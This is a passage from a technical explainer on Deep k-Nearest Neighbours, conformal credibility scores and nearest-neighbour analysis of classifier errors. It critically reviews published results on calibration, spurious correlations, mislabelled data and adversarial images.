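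The calibration examples have to be separate from the training examples. A training example would be among its own nearest neighbours at every layer, and the network has already adjusted its weights to fit it. Its score would therefore be too low, and ordinary new inputs would look unusual by comparison. The original form of conformal prediction needs no separate set, but it retrains the model for every new input and every candidate label, which would take far too long with a neural network.

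### Why confidence and credibility differ

Confidence depends on how badly the other labels fit, and credibility on how well the predicted label fits. In the example, "cat" fits worse than the correct label of any calibration example, so the confidence is 1. "Dog" is clearly the better label, but it also fits poorly. Only two of the 20 calibration examples had as much disagreement among their neighbours, so the credibility is low.

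DkNN's confidence will often be high because of how it counts neighbours' labels. Each neighbour has only one label, so with 15 neighbours the nonconformity scores of any two labels add up to at least 15. The label in second place must therefore score at least 8. With these calibration scores, its p-value can't exceed 0.05, so every possible input would have a confidence of 0.95 or more. This probably helps to explain why Papernot and McDaniel measured high confidence on a large majority of inputs and concentrated on credibility instead.

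Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, show the same gap with a much simpler classifier. The task is to tell two species of iris, setosa and versicolor, apart by the length of the sepal. They have 24 flowers of known species and a new one with a sepal length of 6.8, longer than any of the others. They try three measures of nonconformity:

| Nonconformity measure | p-value, setosa | p-value, versicolor | Confidence | Credibility |
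|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the species average | 0.04 | 0.08 | 96% | 8% |
| Distance to nearest flower of the same species, divided by distance to nearest flower of the other | 0.08 | 0.32 | 92% | 32% |
| Position relative to a band that separates the species | 0.08 | 1.00 | 92% | 100% |

All three measures give the correct answer, versicolor. The first gives it a credibility of only 8% because the sepal is unusually long for either species. By the third measure, the flower is not unusual, because it lies on the correct side of the band. Credibility therefore describes how unusual an input is by one particular measure. In DkNN, changing the layers, distance or *k* could likewise change the credibility of an answer without changing the answer.

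### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction can produce a set of labels instead of one. The user picks an acceptable error rate ε, and the set contains every label with a p-value above ε. In the example, the set contains only "dog" at ε = 0.05 and is empty at ε = 0.10. A prediction's credibility is thus the error rate at which the set becomes empty.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that such a set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε, for any network and any nonconformity measure. If the measure is poor, the guarantee still holds, but the sets contain so many labels that they are of little use.

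The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled them together. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 19 calibration examples, the chance that the new example scores higher than all of them is at most 1 in 20.

This argument includes the new example in the ranking, and so does the standard formula for the p-value:

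$$p_j = \frac{1 + \left|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\geq\alpha(x,j)\}\right|}{|A| + 1}$$

Papernot and McDaniel leave out both added 1s. With the 1s included, the p-values in the example would be 3/21 ≈ 0.14 for "dog" and 1/21 ≈ 0.05 for "cat", and the confidence would be 0.95 instead of 1. The standard formula never gives a p-value of 0, so it never rules a label out completely. With the 750 calibration examples that Papernot and McDaniel used for two of their datasets, the p-values from the two formulas differ by at most about 0.001.

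The guarantee describes an average over many inputs. Shafer and Vovk note that a 95% method can produce an empty set, which is certain to be wrong, or a set of all the labels, which is certain to be right. Anyone who sees such a set has better information than the 95% figure. They conclude that the figure is a probability only before the examples come in, and that afterwards it describes the method rather than the particular prediction. Papernot and McDaniel go further and explain confidence as a statement about the probability that some other label is the true one.

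Exchangeability can fail unintentionally. Shafer and Vovk applied a nearest-neighbour conformal predictor, set to a 5% error rate, to 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The last 2,007 digits, usually used as the test set, differ systematically from the rest. In the original order, the error rate was 5% for the first 7,291 digits and 8% for the last 2,007. After shuffling, it was about 5% in both parts. The share of the last 2,007 with a credibility of 0.05 or less was 7% in the original order and 4% after shuffling, so even a mild difference between two batches of digits made more of them look strange.

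The guarantee assumes that inputs come at random from the same source as the calibration set. Adversarial examples break this assumption because an attacker searches for inputs that produce the desired result, so the guarantee doesn't limit how many of them can have high credibility. The same is true of out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. They may well have low credibility, but only experiments can show whether they do.

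### The cost of a threshold

Using DkNN as a filter means choosing a credibility threshold at or below which the system rejects an answer. The conformal guarantee limits how many clean inputs the system will reject. The correct label has a p-value of 0.1 or less for at most about a tenth of clean inputs. Credibility is the largest p-value of any label, so it is never lower than the correct label's. With a threshold of 0.1, the system will therefore reject at most about a tenth of clean inputs. In the example, it would reject inputs that score 5 or more, and two of the 20 calibration examples do.

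The exact share depends on which examples happen to be in the calibration set. For independent examples without tied scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the share of inputs for which the correct label falls below the threshold varies around its target ε with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{n+2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration examples. For a threshold of 0.1, this is about 1 percentage point with 750 examples and more than 6 points with 20.

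The classifier may be right about most of the clean inputs that such a filter rejects. On MNIST, DkNN's accuracy was 99.1%, or about 90 errors per 10,000 images. If a threshold of 0.1 rejected a full tenth of those images, at least 910 of the 1,000 rejected answers would be correct. A credibility below 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that the answer has less than a 10% chance of being right.

Credibility would be a poor measure of the probability that a prediction is correct, even for a perfect classifier. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that when there are no ties, the correct label's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A classifier that never made a mistake would therefore have an average credibility of about 0.5, and a tenth of its correct predictions would have a credibility below 0.1.

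Nonconformity in DkNN is a whole number, though, so ties are common, especially at 0. In the example, an input whose 15 neighbours all agree has a credibility of 1. If one neighbour disagrees, credibility drops to 0.40, because only eight of the 20 calibration examples had any disagreement. The drop would be steeper on easier data. If all the neighbours agreed for 95% of the calibration examples, one disagreement would lower credibility to 0.05. A threshold of 0.1 would then reject every input with any disagreement, although that would be only about 5% of clean inputs.

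The rejected inputs may also come mostly from a few classes. Suppose common classes make up 90% of the data and rare ones 10%. A threshold that rejects 5% of the common inputs and 55% of the rare ones rejects 10% overall, which is consistent with the guarantee. Comparing each candidate label only with calibration examples of that class gives a separate guarantee for every class, but it requires much more data. For GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, Papernot and McDaniel had 850 calibration examples for 43 classes, or only about 20 per class.

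A similar problem arises when someone looks only at selected inputs, such as those where the neighbours' vote differs from the network's output. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the error rate in a selected group can be far above the average that the guarantee refers to. The correction they describe is to calibrate only on examples that would have passed the same selection.

### The 2018 tests

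Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB. They chose the number of neighbours per layer (75) and the size of the calibration sets by searching over possible settings. They took the calibration images from the test data and excluded them from the evaluation. The table gives the percentage of ordinary test images that each classifier got right.

| Dataset | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|
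| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| SVHN | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| GTSRB | 93.4 | 93.6 |

The biggest difference is 0.3 percentage points. Replacing the output layer with a vote among neighbours at every layer barely reduced accuracy, even though the early layers separate the classes poorly. It also didn't correct many of the network's mistakes, so on ordinary images the case for DkNN depends on whether its credibility scores are useful.

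Papernot and McDaniel assessed credibility and softmax confidence with reliability diagrams, which group predictions by score and show each group's accuracy. In their view, accuracy should ideally match the score, so that about 30% of the predictions with a credibility of around 0.3 are right. By this standard, softmax confidence did better than credibility. They respond that softmax confidence was above 0.8 for nearly all the test images, whereas credibility scores spanned the whole range on datasets like SVHN, which has more images that are hard to classify.

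Neither the standard nor the reply is convincing. A perfect classifier would be right in every group, including the one with the lowest credibility, so its diagram would be far from the supposed ideal. P-values spread across the whole range whenever there are few ties, whether or not the images are hard to classify. SVHN probably produced fewer ties than MNIST because its images are harder, but a wide spread doesn't show that the images with low credibility are the ones DkNN gets wrong. A more informative test would reject the same number of images by each score and compare how many errors are among them.

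Papernot and McDaniel also tested two kinds of out-of-distribution input. For the first, they used images from a different dataset. They gave the MNIST classifier the letters A to J from NotMNIST, a collection of characters in computer fonts, and gave the SVHN classifier the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. For the second, they rotated the usual test images by 45 degrees.

| Training data | Test images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
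|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6% | 33% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9% | 31% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 52% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18% | 33% |

The paper's introduction gives DkNN's credibility on such inputs as "below 10%", but that is true only of the two MNIST tests. For SVHN, the averages were 15% and 18%.

Credibility was lower than softmax confidence in all four tests, as one would hope, since the training data contain few images like these. However, the two scores are on different scales. A softmax over ten classes can't give its top class less than 10%, whereas credibility can be 0. Squaring every softmax confidence would lower all four averages in the last column without changing which images rank as least certain.

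An average also doesn't show how the scores are distributed. The mean credibility would be about 15% if every CIFAR-10 image scored close to 15%, but also if 85% of them scored 0% and the rest scored 100%. Rejecting images with a credibility below 10% would catch none of them in the first case and 85% in the second. The results are a good sign for DkNN, but they don't establish how many out-of-distribution inputs it would catch for a given number of false alarms.

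### Newer scores from hidden layers

DkNN's nonconformity score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are. *CONFINE* (Huang, Lala and Jha, 2024) keeps the conformal framework but uses distances at a single layer. Its score for a candidate label is the average distance to the *k* nearest examples with that label, divided by the average distance to the *k* nearest examples with any other label. With *k* = 1, this is the ratio that Shafer and Vovk used for the irises.

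Suppose that, at one layer, the five nearest neighbours of each of two photographs are all dogs. For the first photograph, the dogs are at an average distance of 0.05 and the five nearest examples of other classes are at an average of 0.50. For the second, the averages are 0.30 and 0.33. DkNN would count no disagreement at that layer for either photograph, but the ratio of the two averages is 0.10 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so the second is almost as close to other classes as to dogs. Ratios also seldom tie, so credibility doesn't jump from 1 to 0.40 because of one neighbour.

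*Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (Vellore and Jha, 2026) applies this score to four language models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, in a method called CONFIDE. The method tunes the choice of layer for each model and task, then uses the standard p-value formula to compute confidence and credibility as in DkNN. For the two smallest models, the best layer was often an early or middle one, whereas Rajani and colleagues got their best results from the last layer of BERT and RoBERTa.

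With RoBERTa-base, a medium-sized model, accuracy rose by less than 1.5 percentage points on most tasks. It rose from 67.9% to 75.0% on CB, a task with very little data, but fell from 74.7% to 43.0% on MultiRC, which involves judging possible answers to questions about a text. These figures come from the best settings in a search over layers and numbers of neighbours, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

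One of their examples shows how much credibility depends on the calibration set. The smallest model, BERT-tiny, was given a true-or-false question from the BoolQ dataset. The average distance to the nearest examples was between 0.16 and 0.17 for both answers, so the representation gave almost no reason to prefer either one, but the credibility was 0.379. Vellore and Jha rightly treat this as a sign of great uncertainty, but a threshold of 0.1 would have accepted the prediction. A p-value of 0.379 means that well over a third of the calibration examples in the comparison fitted their correct labels no better than this input fitted its predicted label. If a model separates the classes poorly in general, an ambiguous input looks normal because many calibration examples are just as ambiguous.

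The totals for BoolQ are more worrying. BERT-tiny answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose correct answer was "false", so it was right on only 26.8% of them. Average credibility was 0.576 for these questions and 0.645 for those whose correct answer was "true", a gap too small to be much help in detecting the errors. The prediction sets for the whole dataset contained the correct answer about as often as they should, but only because good results on the "true" questions offset bad ones on the "false" questions.

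On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, the problem was even worse. For error rates above 0.25, the sets never contained the correct label of an unacceptable sentence. Calibrating each class separately helped on both datasets but didn't remove the shortfall. With exchangeable data, separate calibration should bring every class up to its target, so the calibration and test examples probably differed. Tuning may also have contributed, since the guarantee no longer holds if someone chooses the settings by their results on the calibration set.

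CONFIDE also excludes any training example that the model misclassifies from its neighbour search. This removes noise from the neighbourhoods, and it doesn't affect the guarantee because the calibration set stays complete. But it makes the neighbours less useful for explaining errors. Mislabelled and unusual training examples are among the most likely to be excluded, and they may be the ones that caused the error, like the odd-looking 0s near the misread 6.

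Another weakness of DkNN is that it adds up disagreement across layers, so five dissenting neighbours at the first layer and none later give the same total as five at the last layer and none before. The first pattern is common in ordinary images, but the second is much more unusual. MACS, the method in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025), processes each layer separately. It compresses the layer's activations, sorts them into clusters, and uses the clusters to estimate which classes the input resembles at that layer. It then compares this layer-by-layer pattern with the typical pattern for the predicted class.

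The compression is also meant to make the method practical for large networks. Capelli and colleagues point out that activations in modern networks can easily have more than a million dimensions, which makes methods based on distances between raw activations hard to scale. In tests on two image classifiers, MACS did better than existing methods with a fraction of the computation, but the five reference methods Capelli and colleagues describe don't include DkNN. MACS isn't a conformal method, so there is no guarantee about how many clean inputs a given threshold will reject. Because it compares an input with clusters instead of individual training examples, it also doesn't produce neighbours for a person to look at.

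## What the neighbours reveal about an ordinary mistake

A low credibility score is a reason to doubt an answer, but it doesn't explain what went wrong. For that, someone has to look at the neighbours themselves. Three common causes of error tend to produce different neighbours:

| Cause of the error | Typical neighbours | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Most have the predicted label and share an irrelevant feature with the input | Change only that feature and run the network again |
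| Wrong label | They look like the input, but a label on one side doesn't fit | Ask someone to label the examples again |
| Ambiguous input | They have different labels, and more than one seems plausible | Ask several people to label the input independently |

A spurious correlation is a pattern that appears alongside a label in the training data but doesn't determine it, such as grass in pictures of dogs. The three causes can be hard to tell apart, as with the odd-looking 0s near the misread 6.

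### The photograph of Obama

A ResNet, a widely used type of image classifier, labels a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium as "basketball". Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, argue that such networks associate basketball with black people. They made small adversarial changes to images of basketball in up to ten steps. They called an image a "prototype" if the network still classified it correctly at the end, and a "criticism" if the network got it wrong after a single step. They then compared the people shown in each group.

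| Basketball images | At least one white person | At least one black person |
|---|---|---|
| All training images | 55% | 53% |
| Prototypes | 44% | 78% |
| Criticisms | 90% | 20% |

Stock and Cisse also collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet whose main visible difference was skin colour. The network labelled every photograph of a black person "basketball" and gave the matching photographs other labels. They say the cause is unclear, but mention one possibility, that black people are rarer in ImageNet's other classes. A network could then learn that a black person in the picture makes "basketball" more likely, even though the basketball images are balanced.

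Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten basketball images closest to the Obama photograph at the last hidden layer. Seven show black players and three show white players. In these images the ball is in the air, often near the top, and is similar in colour to the football in the Obama photograph. To test whether the football mattered, they cropped it out. The prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class all show white tennis players with a green lawn behind them. Many of the players wear white, as Obama does, and have a hand in the air.

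Obama's skin colour was the same in both versions, so it can't have been enough on its own to produce the answer "basketball". The answer also depended on something in the part that Papernot and McDaniel removed, probably the ball. However, cropping also changes the background and the person's position in the frame.

The crop doesn't show that skin colour had no effect, because the network may have needed both a ball and a black person to answer "basketball". Finding out would take two more photographs:

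| | With the ball | Without the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Obama | "basketball" | "racket" |
| A white man in the same pose and place | not tested | not tested |

Stock and Cisse's pairs come closer to this comparison, but photographs from the internet never differ in skin colour alone. Papernot and McDaniel accept that both explanations may be true. Stock and Cisse's heatmap for another basketball image also highlights several things, including the ball and the player's jersey and skin.

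The neighbours are weak evidence for either explanation. Among ten randomly chosen basketball images, each with a 53% chance of showing a black person, at least seven would show one about 23% of the time, so seven out of ten is not unusual for this class. A ball in the air is presumably common in pictures of basketball too, but Papernot and McDaniel don't report how common. They also searched only the predicted class, so we don't know whether images from other classes were closer.

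With enough labelled images, researchers can measure how much a network depends on a suspicious feature. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes an example from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' work on detecting a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray. The network's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, was 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for images without. Someone who noticed drains in most of a patient's nearest neighbours might suspect that the network relies on them, but would need a comparison like this one to tell how serious the problem is.

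### Colours and negation

Rajani and colleagues used neighbours to look for spurious correlations in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Each pair is labelled "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first), "contradiction" or "neutral". In one pair, the first sentence describes someone jumping into the air, and the second says that a man's feet are not touching the ground. The correct label is "entailment", but BERT predicted "contradiction".

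The four nearest training examples are about boxers, a woman drinking from a bottle, a woman with dogs and a young lady running. They have little in common with the jump, but all four mention colours and have the label "contradiction". Rajani and colleagues suspected that BERT had linked colour words to that label. They checked with LIME, a technique that removes different parts of an input and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the network's output, and confirmed that the colour words had a strong effect on BERT's answer.

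After training on an augmented dataset, BERT classified the jumping example correctly, and LIME no longer showed it relying on the colours. The dataset grew from 1,666 examples to 8,330 by adding versions of the originals that people had edited just enough to change the correct label. The edited versions should make shortcuts less useful, because sentences with nearly the same words now have different labels.

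But the new data also caused new errors. In another pair, the second sentence says that one man is dressed up for a night out while the other is not. BERT had correctly predicted "neutral" before the augmentation but predicted "contradiction" afterwards. The four nearest neighbours now all contained "not". Three were labelled "contradiction", and the fourth was labelled "entailment", apparently by mistake. LIME ranked "not" as the most important word.

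The word "not" appeared in about 37% of the original training examples and 60% of the augmented ones. That doesn't prove a spurious correlation, because the word could have become more common under every label. In fact, after augmentation the four nearest neighbours of the jumping example all contained a negation too, and they were labelled "entailment". Better evidence is that BERT's accuracy on entailment examples containing a negation was 10% lower with the augmented data than without it.

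The evidence for the colour correlation is less complete. LIME shows that colours affected one prediction, but Rajani and colleagues don't report how often colours appear under each label. SNLI's sentences describe photographs, so many probably mention the colour of someone's clothes. Counting the colour words under each label would show whether the correlation exists in the training data.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) proposes a more systematic search of the neighbours of individual words. Suppose a director's name appears mostly in positive film reviews. Before training on the reviews, the words closest to it might be other names, but afterwards they might be words like "wonderful". The method treats such a change as a sign that the model has replaced the word's original meaning with a spurious one. It uses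 a second model to measure whether the neighbouring words are positive or negative, but that model must be trained on unbiased data, which may not be available in practice.

### Scoring words by neighbour support

Neighbours can also help to find the words behind an answer without anyone having to spot a pattern by eye. In the heatmaps of Wallace and colleagues, the importance of word $i$ is the neighbour support that the answer loses without it:

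$$g(w_i) = c(x, y) - c(x_{-i}, y)$$

where $x$ is the full text, $x_{-i}$ is the text without the word, $y$ is the predicted label, and $c$ is the share of neighbours with that label across all layers.

Suppose a network has five layers and the program finds 75 neighbours at each, 375 in total. For the review that calls an actor "talented and terribly charismatic", 330 of them might be positive, a share of 0.88. If removing "charismatic" lowers the number of positive neighbours to 240, the share falls to 0.64 and the word's importance is 0.24. If removing "terribly" leaves the number at 330, that word's importance is 0.

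Wallace and colleagues compared this method with two others on sentences from film reviews, which averaged about 20 words. One is the ordinary heatmap based on softmax confidence, and the other uses gradients to estimate the drop in confidence without removing any words. For each method, they divided every word's importance by the total for the sentence and counted the word as highlighted if the result exceeded 0.05.

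They also tested whether the "terribly" example was typical. They made 66 examples by taking positive reviews containing "great", replacing it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and putting "terribly" in front. In each example, they ranked the words from most negative to most positive, so a rank of 1 means that the method scored "terribly" as the strongest evidence against a positive review.

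| Method | Words highlighted per sentence | Average rank of "terribly" |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour support | 3.65 | 7.9 |
| Softmax confidence | 5.79 | 1.68 |
| Gradient | 5.32 | 1.1 |

Highlighting fewer words isn't an advantage in itself, since by that standard a method that highlighted none would be best. Wallace and colleagues say the extra words were often irrelevant, but they base this on reading examples. The "terribly" test is more convincing evidence that neighbour support agrees with how people read, but it doesn't show that the other heatmaps were wrong about the network. If the softmax confidence rises when "terribly" is removed, the word was lowering it, and someone trying to fix the network would want to know that.

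Wallace and colleagues also calibrated the softmax confidence, but this didn't improve the heatmaps. According to them, calibration lowers the confidence both for the full text and for the text with a word missing, so it doesn't help separate important words from unimportant ones.

SNLI allows a more useful test because earlier researchers had already identified words in the second sentence that tend to appear with particular labels. For example, people who wrote contradictions often used "nobody" or "sleeping". Wallace and colleagues checked how highly each method ranked five such words per label, where a rank of 1 means the most important word in the sentence. The table shows some of the results.

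| Word | Label it goes with | Rank by neighbour support | Rank by softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | Contradiction | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| no | Contradiction | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| cat | Contradiction | 1.42 | 3.62 |
| tall | Neutral | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| competition | Neutral | 2.33 | 5.56 |
| outside | Entailment | 4.08 | 4.80 |

Neighbour support ranked 14 of the 15 words higher than softmax confidence did, and the two methods tied on "nobody". This suggests that neighbour support is good at finding correlations in the training data. But the test doesn't establish how much the original network relied on each word, because neighbour support measures the neighbours' vote rather than the output layer's prediction.

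The method can also help explain a specific error. Given a sentence about a man in a blue shirt, the network wrongly answered that "a man is wearing a black shirt" follows from it. The heatmap attributed this answer mostly to "wearing", and the colour did not support it. This suggests that the network had learned to associate "wearing" with entailment.

The method fails on repetitive text. If a review praises a film with four different words, removing one hardly changes the neighbours, because the other three still make the review similar to positive ones. Every word may then get a score near zero, although together they determine the answer. The softmax method does better here because confidence responds to smaller changes. Removing several words at once is another option, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the text.

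Wallace and colleagues found that the neighbours made little sense to people for both the film reviews and SNLI. Two years later, Rajani and colleagues found readable patterns in SNLI using BERT, a stronger model. But they present only a few selected examples and don't report how often the neighbours of a misclassified text show a clear pattern.

### Wrong labels

Sometimes a correct prediction is counted as an error because the label is wrong. Stock and Cisse showed people the ImageNet images that the network ResNet-101 had misclassified, and asked whether the predicted class was relevant to the image. All five raters said yes for 39.76% of the supposed errors. Counting a prediction as correct when at least four of the five said yes would lower the error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%.

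These labels weren't necessarily wrong, since many pictures show several things and ImageNet gives each picture only one label. Both "wing" and "airliner" are correct labels for a picture of an aeroplane's wing. Searching the training data for the cause of such an error would waste time.

DkNN can help find these cases. Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images that had high credibility under a label other than the official one. In MNIST they found a 4 labelled 9, and in SVHN a 5 labelled 1. Other images were ambiguous, such as what looked like a 5 that the writer had corrected to a 0. In two house-number images, the label belonged to a partly visible digit on the left rather than the one in the centre. The same search found no wrong labels among the traffic signs in GTSRB. Papernot and McDaniel show only some of the images and don't say how many were real errors, so we can't tell how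 much checking the search would avoid.

Wrong labels in the training data are harder to notice because they don't show up as errors in a test. Rajani and colleagues had observed that mislabelled neighbours tended to appear when the neighbours' vote disagreed with BERT's prediction. To test this, they deliberately changed 10% of the labels in the set of 1,666 SNLI examples and trained BERT on the result. For each validation example, they compared BERT's prediction with the label of the nearest training example, and flagged the training example as possibly mislabelled if the two differed.

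The method's precision was 0.84, meaning that 84% of the suspects had a wrong label, and its recall was 0.73, meaning that it found 73% of the wrong labels. There were about 167 wrong labels, so the method found roughly 122 of them in a list of about 145 suspects. Rajani and colleagues compared this with ranking the training examples by their loss, since a network often has trouble fitting a wrong label. Someone using that ranking would have to check about 65% of the training set, or nearly 1,100 examples, to find as many errors.

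The method can find a mislabelled training example only if that example is the nearest neighbour of some validation example. That was likely here because the validation set had 9,842 examples, about six for every training example. Most projects have far fewer validation examples than training examples, so their recall could be much lower.

Real errors are also harder to find than planted ones, because people tend to mislabel examples that are difficult to classify, and a network's predictions are least reliable on those examples. When Rajani and colleagues applied the method to the augmented data, it found some obvious errors. In one, "a person uses his laptop in his car" was labelled as following from a sentence that didn't mention a car. But they note that not all the examples it flagged were mislabelled, and they don't report the method's precision on this test.

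*CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how well existing methods find real errors in a set of 16,577 photographs of skin diseases. Medical crowd workers checked each diagnosis and judged about 32% to be clearly wrong. The best method was SelfClean, which compares images by their representations in a network trained without labels. It ranked a wrongly labelled image above a correctly labelled one only 58.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other methods did slightly worse than guessing.

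On a version of CIFAR-10 with new labels from human annotators, SelfClean reached 61.1%, so the difficulty of skin diseases isn't the whole explanation. These results don't test Rajani and colleagues' method directly, but they are a reason not to expect a precision of 0.84 on real human errors.

### Ambiguous inputs and rare classes

An input near the border between two classes often has neighbours from both. Bilgin and Gunestas (2021), in *Explaining Inaccurate Predictions of Models through k-Nearest Neighbors*, try to get more information from such neighbours by running them through the network as well. For each neighbour of a misclassified input, they check whether it belongs to the input's correct class and whether the network classifies it correctly:

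| Neighbour's class | Network's answer for the neighbour | What this suggests about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Input's correct class | Correct | The network has learned this kind of example, so the error is unexpected |
| Input's correct class | Wrong | The network may not have learned the class well |
| Another class | Correct | If most neighbours are like this, the input is unusual or near a border |
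| Another class | Wrong, and different from its answer for the input | Nothing |
| Another class | Wrong, and the same as its answer for the input | The input may be unusual for its class |

In one example, a small network trained on the iris data, with three species and four measurements per flower, classified a versicolor as a virginica. The 11 nearest training flowers were eight virginicas and two versicolors that the network classified correctly, and one virginica that it misclassified as a versicolor. Bilgin and Gunestas concluded that the flower was probably near the border between the two species, and a plot of the petal measurements confirmed this.

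CIFAR-10 images were also compared by their representations at an internal layer. The network misclassified a frog as a deer, and nine of the frog's 11 nearest neighbours were correctly classified images of other classes. The network misclassified 3,139 of the 10,000 test images. On average, almost half of a misclassified image's three nearest neighbours were correctly classified images of other classes.

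This result is less informative than it sounds, because Bilgin and Gunestas don't give the same figure for correctly classified images for comparison. The pattern also fits all three causes of error. For example, a deer mislabelled as a frog would be surrounded by correctly classified deer, but a real frog might be too if the network had learned to associate green backgrounds with deer. Running the neighbours through the network adds little if it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, as many networks do, because almost every neighbour then falls into the first or third row of the table, and its label alone shows which.

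*SIC* (2025) describes an error that did seem to come from poor learning. SIC classifies an image by comparing it with a few stored training images, and shows which parts of the input match each of them. In a model for medical images, one stored image contributed to a wrong answer by matching large parts of the input instead of a specific region. This led the researchers to examine the model's representations, and they concluded that it hadn't yet learned to separate the classes well.

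Neighbours are harder to interpret in medicine because many conditions are rare. In *CANDOR*, Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn (2026) studied encoders, which are networks trained once on a large collection of images and then reused with a small new classifier for each task. For an image showing a given condition, they calculated its average similarity to the five nearest images with the condition and to the five nearest without it. They call the image discordant if the second average is higher. For one X-ray of a collapsed lung, the averages were 0.290 and 0.495, and the five nearest neighbours were all X-rays of other patients without the condition.

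X-rays of any rare condition commonly have neighbours without it, so such neighbours don't show that the encoder can't recognise a collapsed lung. If there are 100 X-rays with a condition and 10,000 without it, the larger group will usually contain closer matches by chance alone. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues searched all the chest X-rays in two large collections and found that between 73% and 93% of the images with a condition were discordant, depending on the encoder. When they searched equal numbers of images with and without the condition, the range fell to between 28% and 46%. If an encoder's features contained no information about the condition, about 50% would be discordant in this second search.

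They also compared only X-rays taken at the same hospital and from the same view. Otherwise, two images might be neighbours because they came from the same machine, which is another kind of spurious similarity.

Simple classifiers built on the encoders missed 30.1% of discordant images, compared with 16.5% of the other images with a condition. But they still detected about 70% of the discordant images, and Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues state that their measure doesn't predict which images a classifier will miss. Neighbours from the wrong class are therefore a risk factor for an error but don't fully explain it.

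For patients on the border between healthy and ill, the neighbours' later histories may be more useful than their labels. *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* describes a system that finds the ten participants most similar to a patient, based partly on brain scans, and shows how their cognitive test scores changed over up to six years. If some declined and others didn't, a doctor can see that the case is uncertain and what the likely outcomes are.

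### Tracing errors in generated text

When a language model writes text, the neighbours of its output usually have no labels to count, because the model isn't choosing from a short list of classes. Researchers can still retrieve the training texts with the most similar representations and read them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with this ability built in, called Steerling-8B. For any passage the model writes, a user can see which words in the prompt and which human-readable concepts contributed to it, and can retrieve similar training data. If a concept seems to be causing a problem, the user can suppress it without retraining the model.

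Similar training data may not have caused the output. With images, removing the nearest neighbours often left the classification unchanged. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tries to get closer to the cause of harmful or false answers by combining each text's hidden representation with a gradient, which describes how the representation would have to change to make the answer more or less likely.

Someone who traces a false statement to its nearest neighbours in a hidden layer may get quite different texts from someone who uses gradients. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of ranking training texts by their importance to an output, using seven language models and five tasks. Some methods used hidden representations, while others used gradients, separate text-embedding models or the number of shared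 words. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately well, but agreement between different kinds was low and depended on the task. The study measured only how far the methods agree, so it doesn't show which ones find the texts responsible for an output.

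## How neighbours' labels change from layer to layer

By the last hidden layer, a misclassified input usually has neighbours from the wrong class. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) compared a nearest-neighbour vote at this layer with the network's prediction and found that they agreed for most inputs, whether the prediction was right or wrong. Tracing how an error developed also requires looking at the neighbours at earlier layers.

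A layer's neighbours can be roughly summarised by how many different labels they have and what share of them match the network's final prediction. In the earlier example, a photograph classified as "dog" has one, three and five dogs among its five neighbours at successive layers. The share matching the prediction rises from 20% to 60% to 100%, while the number of labels stays at two and then falls to one. The number of labels is the cruder measure, because 74 dogs and one cat give the same count as 38 dogs and 37 cats.

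### Adversarial traffic signs

Papernot and McDaniel plotted both numbers for GTSRB, using 75 neighbours at every layer. They compared ordinary images of traffic signs with images altered by the fast gradient sign, basic iterative and Carlini-Wagner attacks. The number of different labels among the neighbours fell towards the output in every case, as one would expect if each layer separates the classes a little better. But at the lower layers, the neighbours of adversarial images had more labels than those of ordinary images, and fewer of those neighbours matched the network's final answer.

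Support for the final answer was especially low for images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Papernot and McDaniel think this is why DkNN recovered the correct label for 74.5% of these images, compared with 22.3% for the fast gradient sign method and 13.6% for the basic iterative method. They suggest that the basic iterative method gives an image some real features of the wrong class, so neighbours from that class would appear in earlier layers.

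They also conclude that the ambiguity in the early layers causes the later mistake. The plot doesn't establish this, because it has no comparison with random noise. Noise of the same size might give an image's early neighbours just as many different labels without changing the network's answer. An image whose neighbours have more labels also isn't necessarily closer to being misclassified. If 50 of the 75 neighbours have the correct label and the other 25 are spread over ten classes, there are 11 labels but a clear majority. If 40 have the correct label and 35 share a single wrong one, there are only two labels, but the vote is much closer.

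### Whether one layer must cause the error

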